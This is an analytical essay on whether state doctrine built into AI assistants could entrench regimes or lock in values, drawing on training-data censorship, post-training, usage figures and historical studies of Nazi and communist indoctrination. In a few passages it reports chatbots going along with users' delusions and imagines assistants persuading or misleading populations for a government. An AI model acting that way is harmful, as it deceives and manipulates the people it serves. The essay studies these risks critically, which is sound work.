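# State ideology in widely used AI models and the risk of value lock-in

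## How an ideology gets into a model, and what would count as lock-in

A state ideology is the doctrine that a government treats as official and expects public sources to affirm. Governments spread such doctrines through schools, newspapers and broadcasting throughout the twentieth century, and many still do. Since late 2022, people have also been able to consult assistants, which are language models that answer them in conversation or work inside their writing tools. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known, and Doubao, from ByteDance, leads in China. Some governments require assistants on their territory to follow the official doctrine. Text from state-controlled media also reaches models whose developers never dealt with those governments.

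People disagree about whether state ideology in AI models could entrench a regime's worldview more durably than older media did, partly because they use "lock-in" loosely. The term may refer to a citizen who cannot be persuaded to give up a belief, a model that keeps its slant from one version to the next, or a government that never falls.

### Four points at which a state can act

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next word. Developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a program compares the model's predictions for a passage with the word that came next, then adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. It does this over trillions of words. The penalty for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word, and the average penalty is smallest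 when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

That is most of what one needs in order to see why the make-up of the text matters. Suppose a hundred web pages mention a certain crackdown, and 95 of them call it a restoration of order while five call it a massacre. A model that learned from those pages alone would complete the sentence in roughly those proportions. If censors then delete four of the five, the odds go from 95:5 to 95:1, and nobody has had to write a word of propaganda. (Real models generalise across passages and keep no tally of pages, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

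A state can first influence a model through its pretraining text, by removing text or adding it. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) describes how censors delete posts and frightened citizens write less, while bots and paid commenters fill the space. Yang notes that China bans Wikipedia, whose Chinese-language edition had 1.3 million entries at the time, while Baidu Baike, the government-backed alternative, had more than 27 million. Their shares of a given model's training text could be quite different, since developers choose and weight their sources. But more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, as Yang points out, so a developer anywhere who wants a lot of Chinese text will draw much of it from an internet that the Chinese government curates. This is the only point of influence where a state can affect a foreign developer without any contact, and perhaps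 without meaning to.

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Post-training makes it answer questions and shapes what it affirms and refuses. Developers write or collect answers they approve of and train the model on them. Then they have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and they adjust the weights towards the preferred one. To influence the model at this stage, a state only has to influence which answers count as good. For example, a ministry could give a developer two thousand questions about a disputed border, each with an approved answer, to add to the training set. That is a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data, but it bears directly on the behaviour the ministry cares about. Large companies have dedicated staff for this work, whom officials can approach. ByteDance, for instance, has a post-training team for Doubao's chat (TechNode, *ByteDance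 reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU*, 2026).

The third opportunity comes when the finished model is in use. Developers usually place hidden instructions before the user's message, and they may run separate filters over the question or the draft answer. A state could require, for example, an instruction to describe a certain island as national territory, or a filter that replaces any answer containing a banned politician's name with an offer to talk about something else. Neither changes the model's weights, so a developer can add or remove such a rule within an hour, and the rule does not apply when someone obtains the weights and runs the model on their own computer.

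Finally, a state can decide which services may operate. China has banned ChatGPT, which Yang attributes to fear that it would open a back door in the country's internet censorship. Domestic services register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. China Daily's *China's records growth in internet users and AI technology* (2025) reports 346 registered generative AI services by March 2025, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) carried a count of 748 that had completed the filing by the end of that year. Requiring permission determines which models the public encounters and gives developers who need it a strong reason to accommodate the state on post-training and filters, though it does not by itself put ideology into a model.

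### Lock-in, entrenchment and persistence

The term "lock-in" in this sense comes from researchers who think about the very long run, and they define it in several ways. In its survey of definitions, Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, says the philosopher William MacAskill used the term in 2022 for a situation in which one ideology or value system takes control of a region or the world and persists for an extremely long time. Under the group's own looser definition, a feature of the world is locked in if it stays the same, within some margin of error, from one time to a much later one. The Great Wall of China qualifies by that standard. This definition seems too loose for ideologies, because a doctrine might last three centuries by luck even if people were free to drop it at any time.

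Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed a more exact definition in "AGI and Lock-in" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work). They define lock-in as happening at a particular time. Until then, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever hold values outside it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on whether present events can shape the far future, adopts this definition and accepts that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and milder cases in which early events influence later ones, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty has to disappear.

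Forethought also objects to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because that definition would exclude rulers who could change their minds but never do. Such rulers are among the cases people most want the definition to cover.

Here, value lock-in means that a set of values keeps its hold for a very long time because the means of changing it are gone. Those means are whatever has ended official doctrines before: the death of a leader, a disillusioned successor, elections, revolts, defeat in war, or a generation that stops listening. This definition is compatible with Forethought's objection. If a dictator could still change his own mind but nobody else could change the doctrine against his will, everyone else would have lost the means of changing it.

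Entrenchment is an increase in how long a regime or its doctrine can be expected to last that falls short of lock-in. If a regime has the same chance h of ending in every year, its expected remaining life is 1/h years. At 2% a year, that is fifty years, with about a 13% chance of surviving a century. If control of assistants halved the yearly risk to 1%, the expected life would double to a hundred years. That would be terrible for the people living under the regime, but it would still more likely than not end within the century. For lock-in, the risk has to fall close to zero and stay there. At one in 100,000 a year, the chance of lasting a century is 99.9%. No real regime faces a constant risk, since leaders age and wars come in clusters, but the gap is wide enough that evidence for entrenchment should not be treated as evidence of lock-in.

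Persistence is a still narrower concept, the share of an initial change in belief that remains at a later date. A follow-up survey can measure it. If a week of conversations raises people's approval of a government by ten points on a hundred-point scale, and four of those points remain a year later, persistence over the year is 40%.

A state can entrench a doctrine even when persistence is low, by continually renewing the effect. Suppose each week's use of an assistant adds one point, and 80% of the accumulated shift survives into the following week. The shift then levels off at five points and stays there while people keep using the assistant. Ten weeks after they stop, about half a point is left. A doctrine that fades this quickly depends entirely on the state's continued control of the assistant. If persistence were high, the regime would no longer need that control, at least during the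 lifetime of the people it had already persuaded.

### Four things that might last

It also matters what is supposed to last. It could be at least four things: one person's belief, the distribution of beliefs in a population, the slant of a line of models, or a regime's hold on power. These often change together and are easy to confuse, but any of them can last without the others.

By the end, East Germany's regime was holding on to power without the support of most of its citizens. Its ruling party had governed for forty years, but in March 1990, in the only free parliamentary election the country ever held, the renamed party won about 16% of the vote. Some people's loyalty therefore outlasted the regime, although a vote is a rough guide to belief and some of the 16% must have been voting for their jobs. Formation Research cites the philosopher Toby Ord's terms for the extreme cases. In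 an "enforced dystopia", a small group imposes a world that the rest do not want. In an "undesired dystopia", hardly anybody wants the world they have, but people cannot coordinate to change it. People's belief holds the regime up only in a "desired dystopia", where they want the world they have.

The share of a population that holds a belief can stay the same even as individual members change their minds. Suppose sixty people in a group of a hundred accept the official doctrine, and each year ten believers lapse and ten doubters start to believe. A yearly poll would always show sixty believers, but after a decade only about ten of the original sixty would have believed without a break. Births and deaths have the same effect more slowly, which is one reason governments care so much about schools.

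A line of models could keep its political slant even after the government that promoted it has fallen and its doctrine has lost favour with nearly everyone. Thirty years of that government's newspapers might remain on the web, and thousands of people might keep copies of a model that a national company once released for download. If developers train successor models (later models that learn partly from the outputs of earlier ones, or from human text those outputs influenced) on this material, they could produce assistants that favour a government that no longer exists, even if nobody intends it. This would be fairly harmless if nobody believed the answers.

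Values held by a person, a population, a model or a regime differ a good deal in how close they could come to lock-in. One person's beliefs end when the person dies, and Forethought treats death as the natural limit that has so far kept any set of values from lasting forever. A population's beliefs need constant renewal. A model's weights can be copied exactly and do not age, though its developer can retrain or retire it at any time. Forethought considers the survival of values much more important than the survival of any particular regime or individual. That ranking is reasonable for someone concerned with the next million years, but a person living under the regime might well reverse it.

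### How many people use assistants

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in the autumn of 2026. Adam Fry, who is in charge of consumer products at OpenAI, gave the figure in an interview on 2 November, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A month later OpenAI reported over 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, including businesses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Google and Meta each claim around a billion monthly users for their assistants, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026) cautions against comparing monthly counts with OpenAI's weekly one.

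The broadest official estimate for China, from the China Internet Network Information Center, is that more than 700 million people, over half the population, were using generative AI by the middle of 2026 (Global Times, *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1*, 2026). That was up from 602 million six months earlier (Xinhua, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges*, 2026). About 76% of users said they ask it questions, the use most relevant here. In a survey the center cited a year earlier, more than 90% of respondents named domestic models, whose developers answer to the Chinese state, as their first choice (China Daily, 2025).

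Figures for individual Chinese assistants are less reliable. The Doubao figure in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) is identical to a June estimate by QuestMobile, a private analytics firm, so both probably come from the same count. The numbers below for Doubao's main rivals come only from QuestMobile, as reported in HK01's *內地AI原生APP用戶量排行* (2026).

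| Service | Users | Counted over | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.2 billion | a week, autumn 2026 | OpenAI, via IT之家 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | over 382 million | a month, first half of 2026 | Beijing Municipal Government |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | over 200 million | a day, September 2026 | TechNode, on a LatePost report |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 167 million | a month, June 2026 | QuestMobile, via HK01 |
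| DeepSeek | 130 million | a month, June 2026 | QuestMobile, via HK01 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 50 million | a month, June 2026 | QuestMobile, via HK01 |

Adding up the Chinese rows would count many people several times, because heavy users use three or four assistants, as CIW's *China’s AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* (2026) explains. QuestMobile's app ranking also leaves out assistants preinstalled on new phones. These had 783 million monthly users in September 2026, more than all the downloaded apps combined, according to IT之家's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026).

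According to the same QuestMobile data, the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times in September and spent 132.5 minutes in it, or a little over four minutes a day and less than two minutes a visit.

### The comparison with schools, press and broadcasting

A government that wants its doctrine in assistants will nearly always be spreading it already through schools, print and broadcasting, which also change some minds. To show that assistants add to lock-in, a study would have to estimate how much longer a belief, a distribution of beliefs or a regime would last with assistants than with the older media alone, under the same government, and not just show that a slanted assistant changes some minds.

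Schools, broadcasting and newspapers each set a different standard for judging the influence of assistants. Children have to attend school for years, at an age when they know little else. A pupil spends more time in class on an ordinary school day than the average Doubao user spends with the app in a month. Broadcasting reaches a whole country at once with one message, and listeners generally know whose station it is. Newspapers are similar, except that they leave an archive. Hardly anyone goes back to read thirty-year-old editorials, but they can now be included in pretraining data. An assistant's advantage is that it answers questions people bring to it themselves. A few minutes of this could plausibly influence people more than an hour of the evening news, or less if they treat the answer as one more official announcement.

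The risk of lock-in also depends on what the assistant replaces. If people consult it instead of watching state television, the government has swapped one channel for another, and there is no obvious reason for its doctrine to last longer. But if they consult it instead of asking a sceptical relative or running a search that would have turned up a private blog or a foreign newspaper, they have lost a source the government did not control.

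## The case that ideological assistants would outlast earlier propaganda

The argument that assistants could keep a doctrine in place longer than older media did has seven premises, which an invented case can illustrate. A nineteen-year-old hears from her grandfather that soldiers once fired on strikers in his home town. She asks her assistant, which gives the government's account that there was a riot and the soldiers restored order. When she asks how her grandfather could be so wrong, it says that memories of frightening days are often unreliable, and after a few more questions she is satisfied. She doesn't think of the answer as the government's, and she looks no further. Years later her children ask a newer assistant, and it gives them the same account because its developers trained it partly on text her generation wrote. By then the children are unlikely to meet anyone who would tell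 them a different one.

The premises generalise this from one family to a population. Some of them matter only for lock-in.

| Premise | Needed for entrenchment? | Needed for lock-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Models carry the doctrine | yes | yes |
| Most people consult them | yes, or at least the people who matter to the regime | yes |
| Conversation changes minds | usually | usually |
| People do not discount the source | usually | usually |
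| Few people look elsewhere | yes | yes |
| Later models inherit the slant | no | yes, unless no leader ever wants to change it |
| Nothing outside corrects it | no | yes |

The table includes the word "usually" because an assistant can also work by leaving things out. If the granddaughter had never heard of the shooting, and no assistant ever mentioned it, nobody would need to change her mind.

A government that supervises developers doesn't need each model to pass its ideology on to the next. It can have every new model trained to the doctrine, much as a ministry approves each new edition of a textbook. But the doctrine then depends on whoever is in power, and a reforming leader could have every assistant in the country retrained, probably in less time than it would take to reprint the textbooks. Lock-in requires either that the slant survive without orders or that the people giving the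 orders grew up believing it.

The economist Bryan Caplan explained on Econlib (2005) why lock-in has been so difficult. Totalitarian states need successors who will keep the system going, but as long as freer states exist, they must either expose those future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind their rivals. An ideology can stay entrenched despite some of this exposure, but it can't be locked in.

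### What newspapers and textbooks could not do

Governments have wanted much the same things from every medium. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) compares current attempts to capture AI platforms with regimes' past manipulation of other media. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, reduce their cost and obscure who is accountable, but do not originate them. Assistants would therefore have to differ from older media in some specific way to make a doctrine last longer.

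The most important difference is probably that an assistant can respond to a particular person's doubts. A textbook author has to guess what readers will object to, and printing an objection to rebut it also spreads it. An assistant's user states the actual objection, and the assistant can answer it in private. It can do so again if a relative later finds conflicting evidence, such as a photograph. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which is labelled speculative fiction, depicts people falling into self-reinforcing cycles in which AI helps them preserve false beliefs indefinitely.

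This advantage conflicts with how censors usually work. If a filter makes the assistant offer to change the subject whenever someone asks about the shooting, the assistant cannot talk anyone out of believing it happened. To persuade people, a government would have to let the assistant discuss forbidden events with hundreds of millions of users and accept that it will sometimes say things the government doesn't want said. Some governments may prefer that it not discuss those events at all.

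Assistants could also influence people for much longer than schools or newspapers, since school ends and adults can stop reading the paper. Someone who gets homework help from an assistant at eight and still uses one at eighty would have been exposed to the doctrine for over seventy years, so its influence would not have to depend on what they remembered from school.

People mostly use AI assistants for something other than political opinion, such as a history essay, a translation or a job application. Someone who dislikes propaganda can skip a newspaper's editorial page without losing anything, but giving up an assistant could mean lower marks or slower work. The political content is also harder to skip when using an assistant, because it may come in the same paragraph as the help.

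Assistants would make individual conversation much cheaper for a state that wants to spread its ideology. Broadcasting was already very cheap per listener, but conversation was expensive. A government would need seven million political instructors to talk for twenty minutes a week with each of the 700 million people in China who use generative AI, if each instructor could manage a hundred talks a week. It would also have to worry about what the instructors privately believed. With assistants, the companies and their customers already pay for the conversations, so the state only has to pay for adjusting what the assistants say.

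Unlike newspapers, AI assistants may also replace some of the time people spend talking with family and others. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* notes that autocrats work hard to suppress unions, religious groups and other associations, and argues that companion chatbots could weaken such ties by taking over part of people's social lives.

### Amodei's argument, and the worry about laundering

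Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the assistant Claude, gives one of the strongest statements of this view in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He takes "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis" (cases in which people lose touch with reality during long exchanges with a chatbot) as signs that even present models can have a powerful psychological influence. He thinks that much more powerful models, if they were part of people's daily lives and could influence them over months or years, would "likely be capable of essentially brainwashing many ..." into any ideology. An unscrupulous leader could use them to keep a population loyal under repression that would make most populations rebel. Amodei worries about TikTok as a channel for Chinese propaganda aimed at children, but he thinks a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years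 would be far more powerful.

He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other non-democratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies, which could brainwash their users. He considers domestic mass propaganda illegitimate even for a democracy, and would count some uses of powerful AI for mass propaganda as crimes against humanity.

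The passage is about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He thinks it could be one or two years away or considerably further off, and he says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. The passage is not a claim about the assistants of 2026, when the average Doubao user spends about four minutes a day in the app.

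His two examples also support him less than they seem to. People with an AI girlfriend went looking for one, and in many of the reported delusions the chatbot seems to have gone along with ideas the user brought to it. These cases show that people can become attached to a model and lose touch with reality as a result. But a government would need to persuade people of a doctrine they doubt, which is a different and probably harder task.

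Amodei considers the objection that people could be immunised against propaganda. He replies that such defences would require comparably powerful AI, which ordinary people living under a dictatorship would not have. He also argues that even if several blocs balanced one another, each could still repress its own population. Caplan's dilemma suggests that coexistence is more dangerous for dictators than Amodei's argument implies, because closed states have to keep learning from open ones. But if a closed state could use powerful AI to do the necessary research at home, it would have much less reason to expose its scientists and future leaders to life elsewhere, and one of the main pressures on past regimes would weaken.

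Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get rules that would hurt open models, and David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, has made a similar charge. Amodei rejects the criticism. His commercial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't show which premise, if any, is false.

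Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), a group of political scientists and sociologists, have a more modest worry about models people already use. *State media control influences large language models* reports six studies which they believe show that state-controlled media already tilts models' answers through the training data. They argue that a model separates a claim from its source, "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text". Readers of a party newspaper know who publishes it, but they may take the same sentence from ChatGPT for a neutral summary. The researchers fear that this could make state media control subtler and more persuasive, and that governments will put out more text once they see it reaches models. State outlets are well placed to reach models because they often have no paywall.

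The laundering argument does not depend on personalisation or on future AI. But the six studies examined models and did not measure whether readers changed their beliefs, so the effect on the audience is still a conjecture. The argument also fits foreign models better than domestic ones. People in China can know that a Chinese company made Doubao under Chinese law, while ChatGPT has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. The assistants most likely to reproduce a doctrine faithfully are therefore also the ones most visibly connected to the government. Since China bans ChatGPT, domestic assistants matter most for entrenching the regime at home.

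Other writers have raised similar concerns. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) says that automation lets the Chinese government go from passive censorship to actively shaping people's "cognitive framework". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, suggests that in a world full of persuasive AI, people's beliefs might be "almost entirely determined" by the systems they interact with most, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), written two years before ChatGPT appeared, expected AI persuasion to improve slowly and defences to improve along with it, so that collective reasoning would get somewhat, but not massively, worse.

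### Multiplying the premises

Each of the seven premises sounds plausible, so it is easy to overrate the whole argument. The probability that all seven are true is the product of their probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier ones are true. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how quickly the product falls.

| Chance of each premise, given the earlier ones | First five (entrenchment) | All seven (lock-in) |
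|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 48% |
| 80% | 33% | 21% |
| 70% | 17% | 8% |

A defender of the argument has two good replies. The first is that the premises share causes, so it is wrong to estimate the probability of each separately and then multiply. A state strong enough to control developers can usually block foreign websites too, and a more capable model will probably attract more users as well as persuade them better. Suppose conditions favour the doctrine in half of all cases, where each premise is 95% likely, and are unfavourable in the other half, where each premise is 65% likely. Each premise is still 80% likely on average, but the chance that all seven hold rises from 21% to about 37%.

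Correlation between the premises can also weaken the argument. The harder a government pushes its doctrine through an assistant, the more obvious the source becomes and the more reason people have to look elsewhere. If the chance that people fail to discount the doctrine fell from 80% to 50% because the government had succeeded in getting it into models, and the other six premises stayed at 80%, the probability that all seven hold would drop to 13%.

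The other reply is that a regime may not need every premise to hold. Omission requires only that models carry the doctrine, that most people consult them and that few look elsewhere. At 80% each, the chance of all three is 51%. If omission alone then entrenched the regime half the time, the chance of entrenchment by either omission or persuasion would be about 42%, compared with 33% for persuasion alone. Omission doesn't work well on a young woman whose grandfather saw the shooting, but it works better with each generation, as the witnesses die. It may also be enough for a regime to convince its officials, officers and teachers.

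These replies are good reasons to take entrenchment seriously. They are weaker support for lock-in, because their premises would have to stay true for centuries. Outside correction of the doctrine over that time depends on rival states and wars at least as much as on assistants. Foreign assistants may also do less to correct it than one would hope. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that leading models, including American ones, were less willing to criticise restrictive governments than permissive ones.

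Published estimates of the chance of extremely long-lasting totalitarianism are low, and none is specifically about assistants. Caplan, on Econlib (2008), gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses what it calls a highly simplified calculation to put the chance of a totalitarian regime lasting many millennia or for ever at less than 1%. In its account, such a regime must emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, whereas past ones fell to outside enemies, internal resistance or failed successions. Persuasive assistants would most directly reduce internal resistance, and they might help with succession if the next leaders believed what they were told. They would do little against foreign armies,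 which ended the Nazi regime and imperial Japan.

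## The case that it would fade, and how long past indoctrination lasted

Sceptics doubt that assistants would do much for an official doctrine, because governments have often won agreement in public without winning belief. A student in a country where every history essay has to praise the ruling party might ask her assistant to write one, change a few words so that it sounds like her, and hand it in. Neither she nor her teacher believes it, but the teacher gives it a good mark. An inspector who read every essay in the country would find only loyalty, even though nobody had changed their mind. If most use of assistants is like this, they only make outward agreement easier to produce, and a regime that depends on such agreement can lose it in weeks.

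### Why outward loyalty can vanish

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) set out to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, even though they look inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from abroad, told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told a Swiss audience that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's revolution.

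Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly professing views one does not privately hold. In his model, each person weighs two things when choosing a side in public. One is reputation, the rewards and punishments that come with a stance, which depend on how many other people take it. The other is integrity, the discomfort of professing something one doesn't believe. The benefits of a new regime don't enter into it, because one person's stance will not decide the outcome. Let x be someone's private view, from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of people they expect to back the opposition. Then:

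- value of backing the government = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- value of backing the opposition = F(S) + N(x)

The functions f and F give the reputational reward, which grows with the size of the camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as the public stance gets closer to the private view.

Kuran leaves these functions general. As a simple example, suppose the reputational reward equals the camp's share of the population, and honesty is worth 0.8 times the closeness between stance and view. A person then switches to the opposition once S exceeds 0.5 − 0.8(x − 0.5). A convinced opponent switches once 10% of people have publicly opposed the government, someone with no preference at 50%, and a true loyalist at 90%. The share at which a person switches is their threshold, a term that Granovetter (1978) had applied to riots, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

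One defection can set off many. Suppose ten neighbours all privately dislike their government. Two of them would each protest if they saw one other person protesting. The third needs to see two others, the fourth three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Nobody protests, because nobody will go first. Then the police beat up the brother of one of the first two, and she no longer cares whether anyone joins her. She goes out, the other one follows, the third joins them, and soon all ten are in the street. If the third neighbour had needed to see three people instead of two, the protest would have stopped at two, but an observer the day before could not have seen any difference.

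The theory is much better at explaining why a collapse was a surprise than at predicting one, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's theory in computer simulations, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare. Some unpopular regimes also last. Kuran mentions the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that horrendously inefficient regimes, such as those in Albania and North Korea, survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's communists gave up their monopoly on power less than two years after Kuran's paper appeared, but North Korea's regime is still in power.

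The sceptical case has a more serious problem, which is that Kuran takes private views as given, while a government with assistants would be trying to change them. It would not need to make anyone loyal. With the numbers above, moving a convinced opponent from x = 1 to x = 0.75 raises that person's threshold from 10% to 30%, even though they still favour the opposition. In one of Kuran's examples, private opinion favours the government enough that no change in people's expectations of one another could start a revolution. Over time, people may also come to believe what they at first only pretended to believe. According to a summary of Kuran's ideas on the website Living Economics, private opinion drifts away from whatever people cannot say in public, because someone who has never heard an objection to the caste system may never think of one.

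### What schools and radio left behind

Once a regime has fallen, people gain nothing by professing its doctrine, so what they still believe is a better guide to what it taught them. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used the 1996 and 2006 waves of the German General Social Survey, with about 5,300 respondents of German descent in 264 towns and cities. The survey asked seven questions about Jews, each on a seven-point scale. Voigtländer and Voth counted respondents as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, share the blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

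About 4% of the whole sample met that standard, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did, more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s. After adjusting for education and other personal characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth put the difference between the 1930s group and everyone else at 5.8 percentage points, or 3.9 points when the comparison includes only people born before 1950. The 1930s group were six to fifteen years old when the war ended and 57 to 76 when they answered. People born in the 1920s also had more hostile views on average, though the men among them were no more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because so many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

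The teaching worked best where it matched what people already thought. Parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme had stood for parliament from the 1890s. In the third of districts where they had done worst, just over 2% of respondents were committed anti-Semites a century later, compared with nearly 8% in the third where they had done best. The extra hostility of the 1930s generation was also greatest where these parties had been strong. The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head in a town did not predict how much more anti-Semitic that generation was.

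Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and the Hitler Youth did most of the indoctrinating. They infer this partly by elimination, because both were universal and so left no regional differences to test. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, flight and defeat, which may have affected them in other ways. Nobody asked them these questions in 1945, so we can't calculate how much of the effect persisted. The study can establish that a difference remained five or six decades after the teaching stopped. It also found that about 90% of the generation most exposed to that teaching did not openly express the extreme views to interviewers.

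Communism provides a second test, with longer exposure. Germany's division put people with a common history under two economic systems for over forty years. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for what each person stood to gain. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. East German views were moving towards West German ones, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would take one to two generations to close.

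The shorter end of that range now looks optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found a gap 27 years after reunification, which is about a generation, and found that convergence had slowed. Convergence can slow even if no part of the gap is permanent. A 20-point gap that shrinks by 4% of what remains each year loses 0.8 points in the first year but only about 0.3 in the twenty-seventh, when a third of it remains. The paper also found evidence that East Germans had passed their preferences on to children born after reunification, which is more worrying for anyone who expects beliefs to die with the people who held them.

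It isn't clear how much of this is indoctrination. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the 2005 paper, quotes its suggestion that the effect could come from teaching the virtues of communism in schools or be "simply due to becoming used to an intrusive public sector". Someone who had free childcare for twenty years might want to keep it without ever having believed in Marxism. An AI assistant could reproduce the teaching but not the experience of living with such public services.

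In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker compared attitudes in post-communist countries with those in the rest of the world. People in post-communist countries were on average less supportive of democracy and markets and more supportive of state welfare. The longer people had lived under communism, especially as adults, the closer their views were to communist ideology, except on gender equality. Comparisons between countries are less controlled than the comparison within Germany, and the economic collapse of the 1990s may have turned older people against markets regardless of what they had been taught.

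For a regime still in power, some of the best evidence comes from a Chinese textbook reform. China's provinces introduced a new school curriculum in different years between 2004 and 2010, and government documents stated what it was meant to make students think. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University. They compared students who had just missed the new books with slightly younger students from the same province who had used them, and checked the difference against provinces that switched in other years. The reform often changed attitudes as the government intended, including by improving students' opinion of how China is governed, but the evidence that it changed behaviour was mixed.

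The students attended one of the country's most selective universities and were only a few years out of school, so the study cannot show whether the shift lasted. They also answered the survey in a country where some answers are safer than others. A student who has learned from the new textbook what the government wants to hear might say it to a researcher without believing it, which is the behaviour Kuran describes. Although the design can isolate the effect of the textbooks, it cannot fully separate a change in belief from better knowledge of the approved answer.

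Broadcasting could change behaviour quickly, and the effect could reverse just as quickly. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with and without good radio reception. Between 1930 and 1933, when political news had an anti-Nazi slant, radio lowered the Nazi vote. An earlier version of the paper reported that this effect was gone within a month of the Nazis taking over the radio in early 1933. Nazi violence before the March election doesn't easily explain the change, since it would have affected places with poor reception too.

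Later in the 1930s, radio helped the Nazi party enrol members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been high, and had the opposite of the intended effect where it had been low.

### What made it last, and what ended it

The German studies of Nazism and communism seem to disagree about age. Nazi teaching had its clearest effect on people who were children at the time, while communism had more effect on the old. Both findings may be right. The Nazis ruled for only twelve years, so nearly everyone alive in 1933 was exposed for the same length of time, but at different ages. Under communism, some people were exposed for forty-five years and others for ten, so length of exposure could matter much more. If so, a doctrine can be taught effectively in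 childhood, but also later in life.

In these studies, the most consistent influence on whether indoctrination worked was whether it matched existing opinion. Nazi schooling had more effect when it did, and Nazi radio worked only when it did. State welfare may have kept its appeal in East Germany partly because many people like it anyway. A doctrine that people found implausible or unpleasant, such as that saboteurs caused a shortage, would probably have done worse, although none of these studies tested that.

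Families and neighbours continued to pass on views after the schools had changed. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, a 2012 working paper by Voigtländer and Voth, reported evidence that anti-Jewish attitudes passed from parent to child. Their later article found that in towns where Nazi teaching had been most effective, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more anti-Semitic than expected from the town's earlier voting. Parents could also counter a doctrine. Alfons Heck, a former member of the Hitler Youth whose memoir the article quotes, thought that children like him "never had a chance" unless their parents resisted, and that few did.

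The doctrines lost their official status much more abruptly than they lost believers. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi state, and in East Germany protests grew over a few weeks in 1989 until the government gave way. Private belief then declined slowly, as people lived under other institutions and new generations grew up with different textbooks. In both cases, the beliefs that lasted had not been enough to save the regime. East Germans voted the ruling party out of office at the first opportunity, even though they still favored redistribution.

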